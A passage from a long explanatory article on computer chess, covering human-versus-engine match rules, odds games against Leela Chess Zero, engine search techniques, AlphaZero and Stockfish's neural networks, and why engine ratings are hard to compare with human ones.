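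The plan works best for a player who knows the program's habits. For Bahrain, Kramnik had a copy of Fritz for several months, and the programmers could not change it afterwards. For Bonn, he was due to receive the final version by 1 October, eight weeks before the match, according to the rules reproduced in ChessPro's *Kramnik*, although by another account it arrived in mid-October. Adams signed his contract a month before playing Hydra and prepared intensively for about a week. Only about 20 of Hydra's games had been published, compared with about 2,000 of his.

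Schröder had the opposite problem in 1998, because Anand could buy the previous version of Rebel and study it. Schröder wrote special settings that made the new version play differently and try to keep the initiative, even when that meant playing moves it would normally have rated lower.

Opening books, the stored moves a program plays without calculating, could decide a game before the search began. Hydra's team, which included the grandmaster Christopher Lutz, had prepared a strong new idea for move 14 of the first game against Adams, and Hydra won in 33 moves. In Bonn, Kramnik could see Fritz's book and the statistics for each move on his own screen until the program began to calculate. Between games, the Fritz team could change the preferences among moves already in the book, but could add at most ten plies, and only to the opening of the latest game. Fritz could use endgame tables for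 up to five pieces, although six-piece tables existed.

The Bonn schedule gave Kramnik a free day after every game. Adams played three days in a row, rested for one and played three more, and he mentioned tiredness as one of the difficulties of losing a long match. Kramnik could also adjourn a game after 56 moves or six hours and finish it the next day. In Bahrain he could analyse an adjourned position overnight with his copy of Fritz, which would have given both sides the use of a strong program. In Bonn the adjournment rule did not affect games 1, 2 and 6, which all ended within 47 moves.

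It is hard to say how many points these rules were worth. Kramnik did much better than Adams, but he was a stronger player and they faced different machines. Adams guessed that better preparation might have turned his 5½–½ loss into a 5–1 loss. Kramnik didn't win a game in Bonn, although the rules there were among the most favorable any human had played under.

### Why the level matches ended

After Adams's defeat, Nunn saw little point in more matches under the existing rules and thought that new rules would only delay the machines' dominance. Adams doubted that Hydra's team had anything left to prove. The British grandmaster Nigel Short joked that humans were being offered $10,000 to be humiliated on a London stage for six days. Kramnik's terms were better, with €500,000 for playing and another €500,000 for winning, but a sponsor had less reason to pay that much once the result was predictable.

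Levy thought the public would lose interest in a contest in which "the gladiator will always be eaten by the lion". He proposed odds games, in which the program would start one pawn down. As programs improved, organisers would slow the games down and then raise the handicap to two pawns.

The next few years removed most of the doubt that the matches had left. In 2007 the engine Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest while starting each game a pawn down. In 2008 it played eight games against Vadim Milov, who was ranked 28th in the world and rated 2,705. Milov won 1½–½ when Rybka played Black without a pawn, and 2½–1½ when Rybka had given up a rook for a bishop or knight. Rybka won the two level games 1½–½. Since Rybka could nearly hold Milov with such handicaps, it must have been far stronger than him on equal terms.

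Expensive hardware was no longer necessary either. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, scoring 9½ out of 10 while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's usual speed. Its performance rating was 2,898 against a field that averaged a little under 2,400, but ratings based on such lopsided scores are very sensitive to small changes. A score of 9 would have lowered it by about 130 points. Regan's rating of the moves themselves, 2,905 with a margin of 165, is better evidence that a phone had reached the level of the world's best.

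### Starting a piece down

In 2020, grandmasters who started with an extra knight could still comfortably beat a leading engine, as David Smerdon did when he won 5–1 against Komodo. Since then, the strongest engine at playing with a handicap has been Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network trained on games against itself. An early version, running on a single consumer graphics card, had already beaten the grandmaster Andrew Tang 40–4 on equal terms, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

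A normal engine is poorly suited to odds games because it assumes perfect replies. It therefore evaluates its position as lost from the first move and does little to favor complicated positions over simple ones. Leela's developers added a setting called contempt, which makes the engine allow for a weaker opponent's mistakes. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) credits this setting with making possible Navara's knight-odds match on the website Lichess in March 2024. The developers later trained separate networks for particular handicaps.

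In the table, 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. The engine's score comes first.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awonder Liang, late 2024 | A knight | 3+2 | 8–2 |
| Awonder Liang, late 2024 | A knight | Slower games | 1½–2½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | Classical, eight games | Benjamin won |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match |
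| Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |

Liang, rated 2,687, was the strongest player on record to play an engine that started without one of its knights, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he won one game, drew seven and lost six. All six losses came in the ten blitz games, and he won the slower part of the match. The developers concluded that even strong players needed more time to stay competitive.

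They then arranged the three-day match at classical time limits with Benjamin, the grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue. Leela scored evenly when it started without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The same forum report calls beating grandmasters at knight odds in slow games "a realistic near-term goal".

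Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 games and won only two. This was partly because the engine ran on faster hardware. Nakamura also talked to viewers during the knight-odds games, although he regularly wins strong online tournaments while doing this.

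In 2026 Leela's developers invited titled players to games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. Each side had three minutes for the game, or the equivalent with added time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, using one or two seconds a move. That score corresponds to a lead of more than 300 rating points despite the handicap. The organisers then gave the humans an extra second for each move.

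## Which programming ideas made engines stronger?

Engines gained the most strength from ideas that let them spend less time on bad moves. The first programmers wrote fixed rules to discard moves in advance, but these proved unreliable. In the 1970s the best programs went back to examining every move. Later programs became selective again, but they used the search itself to decide which moves to examine closely. Neural networks now evaluate positions and, in some engines, choose which moves to examine.

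### From selected moves to every move

Bernstein's program considered seven moves in each position, and Mac Hack VI also worked from a list of plausible moves. In theory, considering fewer moves lets a program search much deeper. A full-width search six plies deep, with perfect alpha-beta pruning, examines 85,749 positions at the final ply. With the same effort, a program that considers only seven moves per position can search past ten plies.

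The weakness is that selection errors compound. If the rules keep the right move 95% of the time, the chance that they keep every right move in a ten-ply line is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Choosing which moves to keep also takes time the program could spend searching.

The Northwestern team wrote selective programs up to Chess 3.6, then started again with the 4.x series, which searched every move to a set depth. The Los Alamos and ITEP programs had done this earlier, though histories sometimes credit the 4.x series as the first. Chess 4.x combined full-width search with a transposition table and good move ordering, so alpha-beta saved much more work. It was also easier to correct, because its programmers no longer had to find which rule had discarded a good move. It still skipped some moves near the end of the search, where no likely gain could make up for a bad score.

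Selective search probably delayed progress little before the mid-1960s, because computers were too slow for a full-width search to look far ahead. At ten positions a second, Mac Hack could examine about 1,800 positions in three minutes. Even with near-perfect pruning, a full-width search would have reached only about four plies.

The case for a delay is stronger after that. Mac Hack's best performance rating in the late 1960s was 1,820, and Chess 4.5 performed at 1,950 in 1976, a gain of 130 points in about nine years. At Coles's average of 40 points a year, the gain would have been 360, so progress fell about six years behind that pace. But each rating comes from a single tournament, and few people were working on chess programs. A delay of a few years is plausible, though the ratings can't show that selective search caused it.

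### Searching in rounds and extending forced lines

Chess 4.x also used iterative deepening, which means searching to one ply, then two, then three, and so on. The engine then has a move ready whenever its time runs out, and each round gives it a good order of moves for the next. If each round takes six times as much work as the one before, all the earlier rounds together add only 1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 + ..., or 20%, to the work of the last round.

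As Regan explains, an engine can also use the previous round's score by guessing that the new score will fall in a narrow window around it and cutting off any line that falls outside. If the guess is wrong, the engine widens the window and searches again. Once it has one good move, it can test whether each of the others is better without working out by how much.

Deep Blue searched more deeply after a move that was clearly better than every alternative, a technique called singular extension. Deep Blue's designers had already used it in Deep Thought in the late 1980s, because the value of a whole line can depend on one such move.

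Regan gives a position that shows why extra depth matters. White can give up the queen in a series of exchanges and come out a bishop and a knight ahead. The position then looks quiet because Black has no check or capture, and an engine that stops there rates White six or seven pawns ahead. But Black has a king move that attacks both pieces and wins one of them, which draws. White can also delay the exchanges with a long series of checks, which pushes the king move further beyond the engine's search depth.

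Extensions take time away from other lines and make a search uneven, so one unusually deep line can change the score of the whole position. In Regan's example, scores vary widely between engines and between depths in the same engine. Even changing the size of the transposition table can change the result.

### How the growth per ply fell below two

Good alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective branching factor, the factor by which the work grows with each extra ply, from about 35 to about 6. Regan credits much of the later gain from software to null-move pruning and late-move reductions, but does not say how many rating points each added.

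Null-move pruning became common in the early 1990s. The engine lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still scores high enough for a cutoff, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the engine skips the full search. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a search two plies shallower takes a thirty-sixth as much work.

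This fails in zugzwang, a position in which a player would be safe if allowed to pass but has to make a damaging move. Suppose each side has a king and one pawn. The two pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. The side to move has to abandon its pawn and loses. If it is White's turn and the engine tries a pass, Black has to abandon a pawn instead, so the engine scores White's lost position as a win. Such positions occur mostly in endgames with few pieces, so programmers can switch the method off there.

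Late-move reductions became common around 2005. The engine searches the first few moves on its ordered list to full depth and the rest several plies less deeply. If one of the later moves scores better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. This makes the method safer than Bernstein's list, because the engine can still find a good move that it first ranked low.

Regan calculates that searching late moves three or four plies less deeply can bring the effective branching factor below 2. The table shows the effect using powers of 35, 6 and 2. A real engine visits many more positions than the last column shows, but the growth from row to row is about right.

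| Depth | Growth of 35 per ply | Growth of 6 per ply | Growth of 2 per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies | 1.8 billion | 46,656 | 64 |
| 12 plies | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 billion | 4,096 |
| 20 plies | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 million |

An engine that searches late moves to half the usual depth may not see a hidden checkmate eight plies away until its main search reaches 16 plies. The delay can still be worthwhile, because a 16-ply search takes 65,536 positions if the number doubles with each ply, while an eight-ply search takes about 1.7 million if it grows sixfold.

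Engines can now search to a large nominal depth in seconds, as a test position from the late 1970s shows. It is number 22 of the 24 positions that the computer scientists Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec published for comparing people and programs, and they considered it the hardest. Regan found that Stockfish 8, a leading engine of 2016, settled on the right move only at a depth of 26 plies, which it reached within 20 seconds on one core of an eight-year-old PC.

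A Stockfish search to depth 26 stops many lines much earlier, so it does not cover everything Deep Blue would have seen at that depth. Despite these gaps, engines with aggressive pruning have beaten more thorough ones. Silver's 2014 experiment, in which a new engine on a phone beat an old one on much faster hardware, supports the same conclusion.

### Rybka, Stockfish and testing by volunteers

Rybka, written by Vasik Rajlich, appeared in 2005 and was the strongest engine for most of the next five years. Its advantage is hard to trace to particular ideas, because Rajlich did not publish the code. When reporting depth, Rybka counted its last four levels of search as one unit, so Regan treats its depth of 10 as comparable to 13 or 14 in another engine. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association found that Rajlich had copied from two earlier programs, Crafty and Fruit, which he denied,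 and it took away Rybka's world titles.

Marco Costalba released Stockfish in November 2008, basing it on Glaurung, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad. Anyone could read Stockfish's code and propose changes, but deciding which changes helped was harder.

A typical improvement is worth only a few rating points. A gain of two points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. If half the games are draws, it takes nearly 60,000 games to distinguish that gain from chance with 95% confidence. No small team could play that many games for every idea, and programmers can't reliably judge such small differences themselves.

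In 2013 Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, which tests changes to the Stockfish engine by playing games on volunteers' computers. It plays the changed version against the existing one and stops as soon as the results favour strongly enough either the hypothesis that the change helps or the hypothesis that it does not. Bad ideas therefore use fewer games than promising ones. Stockfish gained about 120 rating points in the first 12 months and reached the top of the major rating lists. By 2026 Fishtest had played more than ten billion games, using over 20,000 years of processor time.

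Testing could also show that code was unnecessary. The Stockfish developers removed 169 more lines than they added for version 4 and still expected it to be quite a bit stronger. They put version 6 at 50 points above version 5, and version 7 at about 60 above version 6. Both figures come from games between versions of Stockfish. Such games tend to exaggerate small improvements because the opponents share most of their weaknesses.

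### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

In December 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. It used a neural network, a large formula whose numbers come from training. Given a position, the network estimated the result of the game and gave each legal move a probability of being worth playing.

AlphaZero did not use alpha-beta. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, adds one new position to the tree at a time. Starting from the root, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

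Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high network probability and that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average result of 0.55 and a probability of 0.5, so A's total is 0.55 + 0.06 = 0.61. It has tried move B four times, with an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.1, so B's total is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. The search therefore tries B next. If B still averages 0.45 after two more visits, its total falls to 0.59 and the search returns to A.

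This is close to Shannon's Type B, with a trained network in place of hand-written rules. It avoids the old risk of permanently discarding a good move, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing. It also makes up for slow evaluation. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or 875 times as many.

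AlphaZero started by playing random moves. After each game, DeepMind's training process adjusted the network so that its estimate of the result moved closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities moved closer to the moves the search had preferred. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that the training took nine hours and about 44 million games, about 20 million of them in the first four hours. It was this fast because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years.

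DeepMind then had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish 8 from the normal starting position. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 130. In one of the published games, AlphaZero gave up a pawn on move 7 and won on move 70. In another 1,200 games from 12 popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of about 78 points.

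Critics objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. Its transposition table had one gigabyte of memory, enough for about 100 million positions, but it searched some four billion a minute. It was a version about a year old and played without an opening book. AlphaZero also ran on Google's own chips, so it was hard to say whether the hardware was equal. DeepMind published only ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins.

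DeepMind answered most of these criticisms in a longer paper in *Science* a year later. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes for its table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. The conditions of the first match had probably inflated the margin, but AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish 8.

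AlphaZero's lead did not last long. By its developers' figures, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, and it still used a hand-written evaluation function. Those figures come from games between versions of Stockfish, so they can't show how Stockfish 11 would have done against AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

### Leela's networks and a small one for Stockfish

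Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero and ran the training games on their own computers. Leela first reached the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines, in the winter of 2018–19, and lost to Stockfish by 50½–49½. It beat Stockfish by 53½–46½ in the next final, and beat it again in 2020.

Leela's developers later replaced their convolutional networks, which built up a picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, with transformers, in which each square can draw directly on information from any other. This suits chess, where a bishop in one corner may attack a piece in the opposite one. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the transformer BT4 was 270 points stronger than the best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation. That comparison used the networks'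 first choice of move without search, so the gain in full-strength play was presumably smaller.

Stockfish had meanwhile added a different kind of network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A large network like Leela's would slow an alpha-beta search too much. NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and it reuses most of its calculation from one position to the next.

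In a simple version, each input to the network stands for one piece on one square in relation to a king. The first layer adds up a set of numbers for each input that is present. An ordinary move changes only one piece's square, so the engine subtracts one set and adds another instead of adding as many as 30 sets again. A capture requires one more subtraction. When the king moves, the engine has to recalculate more. The later layers are small enough to recalculate in full each time.

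The Stockfish developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020, changing how the engine evaluates each position but keeping its alpha-beta search. In tests against version 11, Stockfish 12 won about ten times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. Testers can therefore use openings that favour one side, which reduces draws without favouring either engine.

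Stockfish has won every TCEC final since the summer of 2020. The first of those wins came before it adopted NNUE, so the network can't explain the whole run. The developers also kept improving the engine. Stockfish 14 had a larger network that could specialise for different phases of the game, and new software trained a good network in a couple of hours. In July 2023 the developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation.

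The table gives the developers' own figures for each major release since then and the two before. Each figure comes from games against the previous major version.

| Release | Stated gain in rating points | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

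These gains add up to as much as 222 points, but most are upper figures from the developers' tests. The developers also found that Stockfish 17 needed at most a sixth as long as Stockfish 14 to produce analysis of about the same quality.

### The leading engine in 2026

Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, is the newest version of the strongest engine. It still uses alpha-beta search with extensions and reductions. Its search also uses correction history, which adjusts the evaluation according to patterns found while searching. According to the developers, refinements to the search in version 18 made it much better at recognising stalemates and fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. On the fastest hardware, version 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second.

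Version 18 also gave the network inputs that directly show which pieces are under threat. Version 19 dropped some of those inputs as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. It also went back to a single network, because a second, smaller one had performed poorly in some positions. The engine stores the network's numbers as small whole numbers for speed, and the new training process accounts for this rounding.

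Stockfish's developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The small network learns to approximate the slower Leela network's scores fast enough for an alpha-beta search. Stockfish's lead over Leela is therefore not clear evidence that alpha-beta is better than AlphaZero's method.

Leela came closest in the two finals of 2023, losing each by 52–48, according to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish won the next three finals by scores between 57–43 and 58½–41½. In the final of early 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59–41, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. That score corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points under the tournament's conditions.

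## Can an engine's rating be compared with a human's?

An engine's rating can be compared with a human's only roughly, because engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools. In December 1999 the program Chess Tiger was rated 2,696 on the Swedish list of chess programs, and only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. In a forum post titled *Chess Tiger*, Laight (1999) asked whether this could be right. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, replied that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some of them could easily pass 2,800.

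The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so games within a pool of engines show how far apart the engines are, but not whether their average should be 1,500 or 2,500. Somebody has to choose that average. For it to match the human scale, some of the engines have to play rated people.

### How the Swedish list got its level

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known by its Swedish initials SSDF, has rated programs since 1984. Its members test the programs at home at 40 moves in two hours, usually in matches of 20 games. By early 1995 they had played 41,088 games with 136 computers. SSDF set the overall level of its ratings using several hundred further games against people in serious tournaments, according to answers it published at about that time.

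SSDF lowered that level six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total, according to the table of resets in Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF*. It had also discarded some older games against people because it believed human players had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses.

From the summer of 1991, SSDF based the level of its ratings on 337 games that computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. It did not adjust that level for nine years, while the programs at the top of the list became far stronger than any that had played those games. By August 2000 its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, accepted that the best programs were not doing as well against people as their ratings implied. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, reports that SSDF took about 100 games between people and computers from 1997 to 2000, concluded that its list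 was about 100 points too high, and lowered every rating by that amount.

This was little evidence for setting a new level. The human players in those games had an average rating below 2,400, and only two of the events included very strong players. SSDF also had to guess how much of each result came from hardware that differed from its own. Even without these problems, chance alone leaves a margin of error of more than 50 points either way after 100 games with fairly even scores.

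This kind of error, called an anchoring error, shifts every engine's rating on the list by the same amount, so more games between engines cannot reveal it. Suppose a list rates two engines at 2,600 and 2,500, and both ratings are 100 points too high by human standards. The stronger engine will still score the predicted 64% against the weaker one. The list also predicts that it will score 64% against a person rated 2,500, but it will score only 50%.

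Any chart of the SSDF list has the same error. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), for example, relies partly on SSDF's ratings. A constant error doesn't change the slope of such a chart, but it does change the date at which engines pass a given human rating. At the 40 points a year that Coles measured, a 100-point error would shift that date by two and a half years.

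Sonas thought in 2003 that the SSDF list had drifted too high again. The best programs had gained about 200 points on it in three years, but their performance rating against people had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. He concluded that programs with SSDF ratings above 2,800 would not dominate the best grandmasters. The programs' results at Bilbao, London and Bonn over the next three years contradicted this, as they correspond to a rating of about 2,870. But some of those programs ran on much faster hardware than SSDF used, so he may still have been right about the drift.

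### CCRL's level and its spacing

CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, has published engine ratings since 2006, but these are less closely tied to human play than SSDF's. In May 2012 or later, CCRL cut all its ratings by 100 points. Banks explained in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that they had been much higher than those on other engine lists, and did not mention any games against people. Another tester, Adam Hair, asked whether CCRL should drop the comparison with human ratings and set the top engine's rating to zero. One reader objected that anybody with chess experience knows roughly what 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 means, but the 100-point cut should weaken that assumption.

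In January 2024 CCRL also changed the spacing between engines' ratings, although the engines played no differently. BayesElo, the program that calculates the ratings, had been using default values for White's advantage and the frequency of draws. The testers set it to estimate both from CCRL's own games. According to Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, many weaker engines fell by about 120 points, while Stockfish seemed to gain about 50.

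Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the engine Komodo, offered an explanation in the same discussion. In the ordinary Elo system, two draws count the same as a win and a loss, but as he understood it, BayesElo gives that weight to a single draw. The top engines draw most of their games with each other, so BayesElo places them closer together than ordinary Elo would. The choice of method can matter just as much among weaker engines. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman estimated that CCRL rated engines of about the strength of a good amateur 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT, another engine list. He suspected that the right ratings lay in between.

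The last strong engines to play people on level terms provide a rough check. Deep Fritz 10, which beat Kramnik in 2006, had a CCRL rating of 2,830 at the time of the forum discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player*. That is close to the 2,870 implied by the human-computer games of 2004 to 2006. One contributor thought the CCRL rating was too low because the rules of the Bonn match had helped Kramnik so much.

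Nobody has been able to make a better check since. Kramnik's match was almost 20 years ago, and the phone program won in Buenos Aires in 2009. Regan estimates that the notable games between people and computers under standard tournament conditions number in the low hundreds over 40 years. By contrast, CCRL (2026) calculated its May blitz list from 1,961,809 games between programs. The list rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792, with a margin of 10 points either way. That margin covers only chance in the engines' games, and the uncertainty about the equivalent human rating is many times larger.

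### Other scales, computers and time limits

Human ratings do not form a single scale either. Around 1995, SSDF estimated that US ratings were 150 points higher than Swedish ones for players of the same strength. A later version of the same text, which Laight quoted in 1999, gave the difference as 50. Many computer records from the 1980s use US ratings and most later ones use FIDE ratings, so a chart that mixes them can be wrong by several years' progress.

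FIDE's scale has changed too. Since January 2022, favourites in slow games have scored well below what their ratings predict, according to an analysis published by FIDE. In 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of most players below 2,000, by almost 200 points in some cases. The increase did not affect grandmasters, but an engine that plays like a club player now matches humans with higher FIDE ratings.

An engine's rating also depends on the computer it runs on. SSDF rates each program together with its machine. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the average rating rose by 120 points when SSDF moved in 2008 to a computer with a processor twice as fast and four times as many cores. CCRL instead adjusts the thinking time to imitate one reference computer, an Intel i7-4770K, using Stockfish 10 to measure speed (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September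 2026)*). A new computer can therefore raise a program's rating on SSDF's list without raising it on CCRL's.

An engine has no single human equivalent because people benefit more than engines from extra time. In *Humanized Engine Rating List*, Kaufman (2021) tried to estimate how engines would do against people at two speeds. He put the human gain at 160 points when each side has 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move instead of three minutes plus two seconds. Another forum member asked where the 160 came from, so it is best treated as an expert's guess. The human would presumably do even better at SSDF's slow time limit.

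Even the starting position affects an engine's rating. CCRL keeps a separate list for Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start on shuffled squares. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Chess960, more than 300 points above the blitz rating of version 17.1. Stockfish's developers put the gain between those versions at no more than about 46 points, so most of the difference comes from the rating pool.

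Opponents can also prepare for each other. Programmers used to write "killer libraries", SSDF's term for collections of opening moves chosen to beat particular rivals. SSDF disliked them but decided it could not disqualify the games. It tried to limit the effect by testing each new program against old ones that its programmer was unlikely to own. It also counted repeated games, so a program that kept losing in the same way kept losing points. As Sonas pointed out, an opening prepared against last year's program helps little against a grandmaster.

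People prepared too, by steering games into closed positions that programs handled badly. Results also depended on the kind of event. Sonas found that computers did better as a match against one person went on, probably because the person got tired, but he found no such pattern in tournaments. Engines would therefore rate higher on a list anchored to long matches than on one anchored to tournaments.

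### How Stockfish gained both 631 points and 379

Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 rating points in its developers' tests against earlier versions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) gives the gain as 379 points on the CCRL list, where Stockfish played many other engines. Taken literally, a gain of 631 points means version 13 should score 97% against version 3, while a gain of 379 means it should score 90%.

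The larger figure is inflated because successive versions share most of their weaknesses, so a version that looks slightly further ahead can beat its predecessor in games that an unrelated engine would have drawn or won. Fishtest probably adds to the inflation, because changes that work mainly against Stockfish itself can pass its tests.

But 379 is probably too low, because in 2021 CCRL was still using BayesElo's default values, which compressed the differences between top engines. The gain against a varied field was probably between the two figures, neither of which measures the gain against people.

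The same problem occurs in a milder form on lists with many different engines. Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that all programs had similar strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books. A program slightly better at these would beat other programs heavily but gain less from this advantage against people. He concluded that SSDF's top ratings were too high and its bottom ones too low. If so, no single correction could fix the list, and the error would be larger for engines rated further from those that had played people.

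Subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on another adds a further error. To estimate Stockfish 13's lead over an old program, Rebel 6, hippke subtracted Rebel's rating of 2,415 on SSDF's December 1996 list from Stockfish's 3,544 on a much later list and got 1,129 points. SSDF's correction in 2000 would have lowered Rebel's rating to 2,315 and increased the difference to 1,229, although neither program had changed.

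### Rating the moves instead of the results

Regan tried to avoid the problem of separate pools by rating the moves themselves. His Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) uses the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate nearly every legal move in each position of a game. A statistical model then compares the player's moves with Rybka's values. Regan trained the model on thousands of games by people rated from 1,600 to 2,700, so it can estimate the human rating typical of moves of that quality. A player whose errors are as frequent and as serious as those of a typical 2,400 player gets an IPR of about 2,400.

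The calculation leaves out the first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead. It also adjusts for the larger errors, as measured by an engine, that people make when one side has an advantage.

Researchers had earlier tried to measure strength without using game results. Bratko and Kopec gave their 24 test positions to programs and to people in six rating groups, and stronger players solved more of them. In 2006 Bratko and Matej Guid used Crafty to judge the moves in every world championship match. Regan's method adds a human rating scale and margins of error.

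The main advantage is that an IPR comes directly from human games, without a chain of engines that played only one another. It also gets more information from a short match. Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov in 1997 gave six results but 205 moves to assess. The margins in the table cover two standard errors.

| Year | Engine and event | Engine's IPR | Moves | Opponents' IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
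| 1978 | Chess 4.7 against Levy | 2,120 ± 490 | 159 | 2,280 ± 415 |
| 1983 | Belle at the US Open | 2,180 ± 300 | 279 | 2,175 ± 320 |
| 1988 | HiTech in open tournaments | 2,495 ± 270 | 188 | 2,165 ± 385 |
| 1988 | HiTech against Denker | 3,085 ± 275 | 97 | 2,100 ± 555 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2,850 ± 190 | 205 | 2,585 ± 260 |
| 2005 | Hydra against Adams | 3,160 ± 115 | 210 | 2,825 ± 175 |
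| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 2,985 ± 160 | 208 | 2,740 ± 265 |
| 2015 | Jonny at the world computer championship | 2,970 ± 110 | 432 | 3,035 ± 50 |

The early programs' ratings have such wide margins of error that they are of little use. Chess 4.7's rating could have been anywhere from 1,630, the level of an ordinary club player, to 2,610, the level of a strong grandmaster. That range includes both its tournament rating of 2,030 and its performance rating against Levy. The performance rating is about 2,230 when calculated from Levy's FIDE rating, which Regan gives as 2,380, and 2,360 on the US scale.

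Deep Blue's lead of 265 points over Kasparov is smaller than the combined margin of error, about 320 points, so it could be due to chance. Hydra's lead of 335 points over Adams is larger than its margin of about 210, so Hydra almost certainly played more accurately than Adams.

The two HiTech rows show that the margins don't cover every source of error. HiTech did not improve by 590 points in one year (Regan dates the Denker match to 1989), and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Denker played badly, by Regan's measure, and it is easier to find good moves against weak resistance. Regan says that an IPR currently reflects a player's accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems the player sets for the opponent. A person who plays a slightly inferior move to confuse a computer loses IPR points for it, even if the plan works.

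An IPR also measures agreement with Rybka 3. A player who finds a better move than Rybka's gets a lower rating for it, which rarely affects amateurs but greatly affects engines stronger than Rybka. Regan thinks the method probably stops distinguishing between levels of play below 3,100. The human games he used stop at a rating of 2,700, so any higher figure is an extrapolation.

The last row of the table suggests that he is right. Jonny scored 7 out of 8 at the 2015 championship, yet its IPR is 190 points below Hydra's from ten years earlier. The next four engines also have lower IPRs than Hydra. No other evidence suggests that the best engines got worse in those ten years. An IPR can support the claim that engines passed the best humans, but it can't confirm that a modern engine is 600 or 800 points ahead.

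### What a rating of 3,600 means

A rating of 3,600 predicts an engine's results against other engines on the same list, under the same test conditions. It can't be used to predict results against an engine rated on another list, or on the same list before a reset.

It is also safe to say that such an engine is stronger than any human, whatever the exact level of the list. Programs already played at about 2,870 against grandmasters in 2004 to 2006, and current engines are far stronger than those programs.

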